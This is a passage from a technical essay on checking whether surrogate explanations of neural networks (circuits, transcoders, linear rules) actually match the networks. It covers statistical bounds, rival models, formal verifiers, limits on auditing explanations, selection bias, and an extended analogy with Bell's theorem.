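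Their replacement is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the rival gives to the classifier's own answer. This penalises agreement without dictating which other answer the rival should choose. Across 130 combinations of data and classifier, the new formula found the largest discrepancy in almost 80%. A larger discrepancy is better because a weak rival makes the bound look tighter than it should be. Even with the new formula, the bound failed more often than it should have when the researchers asked for very high confidence.

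Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, point out that where old and new inputs overlap, training pushes the rival to agree and disagree at once. They therefore train another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and give less weight to disagreement on new inputs that resemble old ones. This cut the average gap between the error bound and the true error from about 15 to 12 percentage points, but the bound held in only 93.4% of cases, down from 98.9%.

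The formula from Marchant and colleagues seems safer for comparing surrogates, since the aim is to find disagreements and running the network exposes a false alarm quickly. It also fits the adaptation, because their general version lets the rival agree with one model on old inputs and disagree with another on new ones. Mishra and Liu trained 30 rivals for each case and kept the one with the largest discrepancy, which takes little compute for linear functions but could take a great deal for transcoders.

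A rival can also help detect when deployment inputs have shifted away from the test distribution. If it can disagree with the original model much more on a new batch of inputs than on an ordinary batch, the new batch probably contains something unfamiliar. Marchant and colleagues tested this on heart disease records in batches of only 10 patients. With their formula, a randomly chosen shifted batch scored higher than an ordinary one 91% of the time, compared with 82% for an earlier formula.

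### Proving agreement over a whole domain

Sampling and searching can find a disagreement but cannot prove that none exists. For some networks, a program called a verifier can prove it. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes two standard claims that a verifier might prove about two networks and a set of inputs: that their outputs differ by less than a tolerance ε on every input, or that their top answers are the same on every input.

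A verifier commonly starts with a range for each input feature and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could take. It deliberately overestimates these ranges so that they include every possible value. If the final ranges rule out a disagreement, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier splits the inputs into smaller regions and repeats the calculation, and it may eventually find an actual input on which the networks disagree.

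The number of regions can grow very large. Teuber and colleagues prove that checking whether two ReLU networks always give the same top answer is coNP-complete, and others had already proved this for the version that allows outputs to differ within a tolerance. So a counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that none exists.

Proving that a surrogate matches a network is easier when their weights are similar, as when the surrogate is a pruned copy. Teuber and colleagues track the difference between the two through the layers, instead of calculating each network's ranges separately and comparing them at the end. For proving that the outputs agree within a tolerance, the typical speed-up was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons with other tools. Tracking differences did not help prove that the two networks always give the same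 top answer, so they propose a weaker claim that requires the answers to match only where the network is confident. This is easier to prove over large regions, but it leaves out low-confidence inputs, where a surrogate is more likely to give a different answer.

Hadad and colleagues used a verifier while searching for a circuit. They joined the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, and removed a component only if the verifier could prove that the two outputs stayed close throughout a small region around each chosen image. They compared the resulting circuits with those from an ordinary search, which checked only sampled inputs.

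| Images | Ordinary circuits that stay close throughout the region | Time, ordinary search | Time, verified search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the verified circuits stay close throughout the region, because the search rejected any that didn't. They were only slightly larger than the ordinary ones, averaging 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6 for handwritten digits, so the ordinary search had missed small circuits that had the guarantee. Each verified circuit took up to 50 minutes to find on small image networks, and the guarantee covers only small changes to particular images.

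Somani went further, to a language model the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double, on a declared domain of 1,280 prompts. Ordinary attention multiplies variable quantities together, which made a direct proof impractical, so Somani rebuilt the model with simpler attention and activation functions and no normalisation steps. Somani also replaced two attention heads with small programs that choose positions by fixed rules, then tuned only the weights that carry the programs' results into the rest of the model.

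The final circuit has three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from there to one of the program heads, and from that head to the output. The verifier proved in 67 seconds that the circuit follows a simple rule for closing quotations on all 1,280 prompts. Somani acknowledges that running every prompt would have established this too. But testing examples could not have established the verifier's other result, that the answers stay the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each number of the model's final internal state.

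Somani verified the rebuilt model's circuit, not the original model's way of doing the task. Before the programs were inserted, the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 answers right with the two attention heads removed, so it had another way to get most of them. A solver also found a counterexample on a short artificial input outside the declared domain. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover such inputs.

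In another of Somani's experiments, a short program meant to explain how a circuit chooses quotation marks matched the circuit on every example used to select the program. A solver then found an input on which they differed, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. The circuit chose a single closing mark, and the program chose a double one. The program's choice looks like the sensible one, so comparing the program with correct answers would probably not have exposed the mismatch.

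### Checking explanations from outside

All of these methods require someone to run the network on inputs of their choice. A rejected job applicant cannot do that, nor can a group of applicants who share their results. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) examine what such people can check with only a random collection of cases, each with the network's decision and an explanation.

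In this framework, an explanation consists of a simple rule and a region around the case where the rule is supposed to match the network. LIME and several similar methods fit this description, but SHAP does not. The obvious check is whether the rule matches the network on other cases in the region, but there may not be any to test. If each region covers one applicant in 10,000, an applicant in a group of 1,000 will usually be the only one in their region.

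Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that using the data more cleverly does not avoid this problem. Let λ be the share of all cases that the smallest region covers. Any auditing method with fewer than roughly 1/λ cases fails at least a third of the time for some network and set of explanations. They also give a method that succeeds with a number of cases proportional to 1/λ, apart from minor factors. It splits the cases into two groups and uses one to check the explanations given for the other.

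For data with many features, 1/λ can be extremely large. In one example, the cases lie on three nested spheres, and the network gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. If a linear rule for a point on the outermost sphere has a ball as its region, then either the rule is wrong on at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball contains at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that fraction is less than one in a billion.

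A regulator with access to the network could avoid this obstacle by running it on made-up inputs from the region. Some of those inputs might describe applicants who could not exist, so the regulator would still have to decide which ones count. Even a successful audit would show only that the rules match the network's decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that an explanation could pass an audit and still mislead people in other ways.

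### Fixing the surrogate before choosing the tests

The 3/n bound assumes that the test inputs did not influence the surrogate. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 candidate circuits, each of which disagrees with the network on 1% of inputs. On 300 random inputs, each candidate has about a 5% chance of a perfect score, so around 50 of them will probably get one. If the researcher reports one of those 50 and applies the usual bound, they will claim 95% confidence even though chance alone would almost certainly have produced a perfect score among the candidates.

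If the researcher fixed the 1,000 candidates before seeing the test inputs, a stricter calculation can correct for the selection. A perfect score on 3,000 inputs then bounds the disagreement rate at about 0.33% instead of 0.1%. The researcher can't make such a correction if they keep adjusting the surrogate in response to the test without tracking the alternatives.

Somani's search for a circuit that matches brackets shows that a perfect score can disappear quickly. In each round, Somani chose a circuit using all the prompts seen so far, then tested it once on new prompts.

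| Prompts used to choose the circuit | New prompts | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 512 |

The first circuit had been right on all 256 prompts used to choose it. After each failure, Somani added the new prompts to the set used to choose circuits and never tested on them again. The last circuit passed, but only by keeping all 144 attention heads, so it hardly simplifies the model. In that final round, a 17-connection circuit for quotation marks got one of the 512 new prompts wrong, although the quotation circuits had made no errors in either earlier round.

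Physicists keep the settings in a Bell test independent of the hidden variable because a model that has the settings in advance can reproduce any correlation. Researchers testing a surrogate need independent inputs for a similar reason, but they also need inputs chosen to expose its failures. Random inputs, drawn without regard to the surrogate, give an estimate of how often it fails. Once the surrogate is fixed, researchers can also use worst-case searches and rivals to choose inputs where it is likely to fail. These methods are better at finding a failure, but the share of failures among the inputs they find is not an estimate of the failure rate in use.

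### A worked procedure

Suppose the bank uses the surrogate that flags large payments abroad, and is about to open branches in countries that share its currency.

1. The bank writes down which payments the surrogate has to cover, including those from the new branches. It counts any difference in flagging as a disagreement.
2. It fixes the surrogate and draws 3,000 fresh payments from its records. There are no disagreements, so the rate on such payments is at most about 0.1%. But the network flags only about 30 of them, and for flagged payments the bound is nearly 10%. Drawing 300 flagged payments lowers that to 1%.
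3. It trains a rival that matches the network on the recorded payments and disagrees with the surrogate on payments the new branches could produce. The rival flags large payments in a foreign currency, and the two disagree about large payments abroad in domestic currency.
4. It runs the network on several of these payments. The network flags none of them and the surrogate flags them all.
5. It fits the same kind of surrogate again with these payments included. A rule based on currency now matches every payment, so the old data caused the mismatch, not the form of the surrogate. If no rule of this form had matched, the bank would have had to allow more complicated ones.
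6. It tests the new surrogate on inputs that played no part in fitting it, and also on the payments that defeated the old one. With three yes-or-no fields it can simply run all eight combinations, which proves agreement over the whole domain. With 20 fields there are about a million combinations, still few enough to run. With 100 fields the bank would need a verifier, or would have to settle for a statistical bound and a thorough search.

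## How far the comparison with Bell's model holds

The bank could replace its failed rule with a better one of the same form. A physicist whose local model fails for the singlet state cannot find a better local model that matches every correlation. To see how much of Bell's argument applies to surrogates, it helps to divide it into five premises:

1. The tests cover only some settings.
2. The model agrees with quantum mechanics at those settings.
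3. The model belongs to a restricted class, the local models.
4. Quantum mechanics breaks a bound that every model in the class obeys.
5. The experimenters choose their settings independently of the hidden variable.

### Agreement on partial tests

Nearly every surrogate passes tests that cover only some inputs, since researchers have little reason to publish one that fails. Many methods are designed to match the network only near a given input. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, all fit a linear function to the network around a single input. They differ only in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure error.

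Testing only some inputs can matter even within a task that looks uniform. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports circuits for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, found on prompts from different templates. The circuits formed two groups, with substantial overlap inside each group and almost none between them. A researcher whose templates all led to circuits in one group would have no sign that the other existed.

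Bell's pair model matches quantum mechanics exactly at 0°, 90° and 180°, while most surrogates match their networks only approximately, even on the test inputs. An imperfect score is some warning, but it also makes it easy to dismiss a real mismatch as ordinary approximation error.

### A bound on the whole class

Every surrogate has some form and so belongs to a class, but the class matters only if it excludes the network. A circuit of unlimited size can be the whole network, and a large enough decision tree can match any function on a finite set of inputs. Without a size limit, neither class has a bound that a network could violate.

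*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two problems. Explanations are misspecified when even the best one of the permitted form fits poorly, and non-identifiable when several incompatible ones fit equally well. Local models of the singlet state are misspecified. Explanations of the small XOR network studied by Méloux and colleagues were non-identifiable, because 85 circuits fit it perfectly. Fixing misspecification requires a different or larger class of explanations. When too many explanations fit well, researchers can restrict the class further or test the network in more ways.

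Most of the mismatches that researchers have found are not known to come from the surrogate's form:

| Surrogate | Mismatch | Could the same form do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, for XOR | off by at least 0.5 on some input | no |
| Linear, for house prices at middle incomes | misses about 35% of the variance | no, it is already the best linear fit |
| Circuit found on addition | fails on the box task | yes, a circuit of equal size did well on both |
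| Transcoder for absolute values | memorises one input | yes, two units per number are enough |
| Cross-layer transcoder for two XORs and an AND | skips the second step | yes, it could copy the network's five neurons |
| Four-dimensional attention, for brackets | fails on new arrangements | unknown, since nobody has refitted it |

Sometimes a bound exists but does not explain the failure. If only k units of a transcoder are active, its Jacobian is a sum of k rank-one matrices, which limits how well it can match the Jacobian of the layer it replaces. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds that a sparse selection of the layer's own neurons achieves most of the match this limit allows. In late layers, six transcoders for Gemma 3 models scored 0.1 to 0.2 below the neurons, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the transcoders' distance from the limit therefore seems to come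 from what they learned, and better transcoders of the same sparsity may exist.

### Independent tests

Bell ended his paper by cautioning that quantum predictions might hold only when the instruments are set early enough to reach "some mutual rapport" by exchanging signals no faster than light. He therefore considered it crucial to run experiments that change the settings while the particles are in flight.

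Later work calculated how much λ must depend on the measurement settings for a local model to match the quantum predictions. *The significance of measurement independence for Bell inequalities and locality* (Hall, 2015) describes a model that keeps Bell's sign rule and changes only the distribution of λ. The probability of each direction is proportional to |λ·a|, so directions near the first setting a, or near its opposite, become more likely. This turns the straight line into −cos θ at every angle. The hidden variable then carries at most 0.279 bits of information about the settings, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Hall's own model, in which λ depends on both settings, needs less than 1/15 of a bit. For the four CHSH settings alone, *Relaxed Bell Inequalities with Arbitrary Measurement Dependence for Each Observer* (2018) gives about 1/22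 of a bit and conjectures that no local model can match the quantum predictions with less.

A small neural network can use the same dependence. *Machine Learning meets Quantum Foundations* (2020) describes Steven Weinstein's network, which reproduces the quantum statistics accurately with four hidden units because those units may be correlated with the settings.

Interpretability researchers often break this independence unintentionally. Han and colleagues knew of no LIME implementation that checks its fit on held-out inputs, so LIME can overfit the few inputs it samples. Rai and colleagues explain that a circuit is generally the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reaches a target score, often 80%, on the held-out test set. That score is then no longer independent evidence for the circuit.

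A small leak of information can make results misleading here too. Choosing one of 1,000 candidate circuits by their scores on 300 inputs transfers at most 10 bits from the inputs to the choice, or about 0.03 bits per input. This is only loosely comparable to Hall's figures, but in the earlier example this much selection was enough to make a perfect score nearly worthless. The problem is easier to fix than in physics because researchers can draw new inputs.

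### Differences between particles and networks

Bell's theorem excludes local models of any complexity, so adding detail to λ cannot make such a model match all the quantum predictions. Adding terms can often repair a surrogate, as one product term does for XOR. Toner and Bacon showed that Bell's model can also be repaired, since allowing one bit of communication per pair makes the imitation exact. But in a properly timed Bell test, that bit would have to travel faster than light, whereas no physical law rules out adding an interaction term to a surrogate.

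The distance between the particles is the reason to expect that the result of measuring one doesn't depend on the setting used to measure the other. Nothing in a network corresponds to that distance. Researchers choose an additive surrogate because people can read it, and they have no comparable reason to expect the network itself to be additive, since its later layers exist largely to combine features.

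Two papers calculate the CHSH quantity for networks, but they compare the hidden variable to a representation shared by several tasks rather than to a surrogate. In *On Emergences of Non-Classical Statistical Characteristics in Classical Neural Networks* and its successor, *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a small network reads four bits and performs two tasks at once. One task is to output either x₁ or x₁ XOR x₂, and the other is to output either x₃ or x₃ XOR x₄. A correct answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1.

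The researchers trained a separate network for each of the four pairs of tasks. In the later paper, networks with three hidden neurons had an average correlation of 0.53 when both tasks were XOR and 0.91 to 1.00 for the other pairs, so S averaged 2.31. In some runs in the earlier paper, S reached about 3.5, which is more than any quantum state allows. With enough neurons, S settled at 2.

Each of the four correlations behind these values comes from a different network, as if a physicist had switched to a new source of particles for every pair of settings. The values therefore do not mean that the networks behave like entangled particles. Wu and colleagues note that one network doing all four tasks from a shared representation could never exceed 2, so the CHSH limit cannot be used to detect a bad surrogate. A useful limit has to be derived from the surrogate's form, as the interaction contrast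 is.

Researchers can also observe far more of a network than physicists can of a pair of particles. Each pair gives one result per side, so nobody sees both A₁ and A₂ for the same λ, and physicists have to compute S from averages over different pairs. With a network, researchers can directly observe all four outputs in an interaction contrast, then look inside the network for the component that combines the features.

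This access often makes a theorem unnecessary. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) find in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that once someone has specified what they want to know, running the network repeatedly can do better than many complex methods of scoring features.

Bell had a formula for the quantum correlation at every setting, so he could prove on paper, before any measurements, that quantum predictions conflict with local models. A network's weights also define its output exactly, but they are too numerous to reason about by hand, and verifiers handle only small or specially rebuilt networks. For most networks, a researcher who has a bound on a class of surrogates still has to search for inputs on which the network violates that bound.

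### Does the comparison add anything?

Most of the mismatches in the table came from narrow data or from training, so a sceptic could fairly say that they show only that extrapolation is risky. The comparison with Bell's model isn't needed to justify wider tests in those cases.

Han and colleagues turned the general warning into a theorem. They define the distance from a network to a class of surrogates as the smallest worst-case error any surrogate in the class can achieve. No matter how well a surrogate fits the network around one input, its error reaches at least this distance in some other neighbourhood. The proof is short because, by definition, every surrogate in the class has an error this large at some input, and the new neighbourhood only has to include that input. If the network belongs to the class, the distance is zero and the theorem does not imply that a surrogate will have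 any error.

An argument like Bell's can give both the size of the distance and the settings or inputs that reveal it, while the theorem gives neither. For the singlet state, the distance to the local models is between 0.207 and 0.2105, and measurements at the standard CHSH angles reveal it. For XOR and additive surrogates, the distance is 0.5, and four inputs are enough to reveal it.

Statisticians were calculating interaction contrasts decades before Bell's paper, and the comparison adds no new mathematics to the additive case. It is useful as a source of ideas for what to try on other surrogates.

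One suggestion from the comparison is to test surrogates on combinations of feature changes. In Bell's pair model, each particle's results are correct at every setting when taken alone, and errors appear only in the joint results. Someone who changes only one feature at a time can likewise miss an additive surrogate's errors.

The other is to ask, when a surrogate fails, whether anything of the same form could have succeeded. Bilodeau and colleagues have answered this for some explanations that are not surrogates in the narrow sense. They study methods whose feature scores add up to the difference between the network's output and a baseline, and whose scores for a sum of two networks equal the sum of the scores for each. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For moderately rich classes of models, any such method can do no better than random guessing at inferring some aspects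 of a model's behaviour.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a ranking of features by importance cannot always be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose two models fit the data equally well and use two nearly identical features, but one relies mainly on the first feature and the other on the second. A faithful ranking must differ between the models, so it cannot also be stable, which requires the same ranking for both. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. The core proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it.

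Neither result depends on Bell's theorem, so researchers can find limits on whole classes without the comparison. The comparison is still useful for surrogates such as small circuits, because researchers usually report that one circuit failed, and it prompts them to ask whether every circuit of that size would.

### When a surrogate passes

The opposite mistake is to treat a satisfied inequality as proof that a surrogate is right. Fine's theorem may seem to support this, because when each side has two settings, satisfying every version of the CHSH inequality guarantees that some local model fits. *A Relevant Two Qubit Bell Inequality Inequivalent to the CHSH Inequality* (Collins and Gisin, 2003) extends the guarantee to two settings on one side and any number on the other.

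With three settings on each side, satisfying the CHSH inequalities no longer guarantees that a local model exists. The polytope of local models has 684 faces, of which 36 only require probabilities to be non-negative, 72 are CHSH inequalities, and 576 are versions of a single new inequality. Collins and Gisin give an example of a mixed state that satisfies CHSH for all settings but violates the new inequality, though only by 0.013. For larger numbers of settings, deciding whether any local model fits is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

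A network can also satisfy a bound simply because it has learned too little. The networks that Wu and colleagues trained with one hidden neuron had an average S of −0.02, well within the limit. They were too small to learn most pairs of tasks, and when answers are close to guesses, the products of those +1 and −1 answers average near zero.

Even a bound that holds on every input shows only that some surrogate of the right form could match the network. Suppose a network computes x₁ + x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1. Its contrast is zero, and an additive surrogate can match it on all four inputs. But a surrogate that always outputs 0 is also additive, and it is wrong on three of them.
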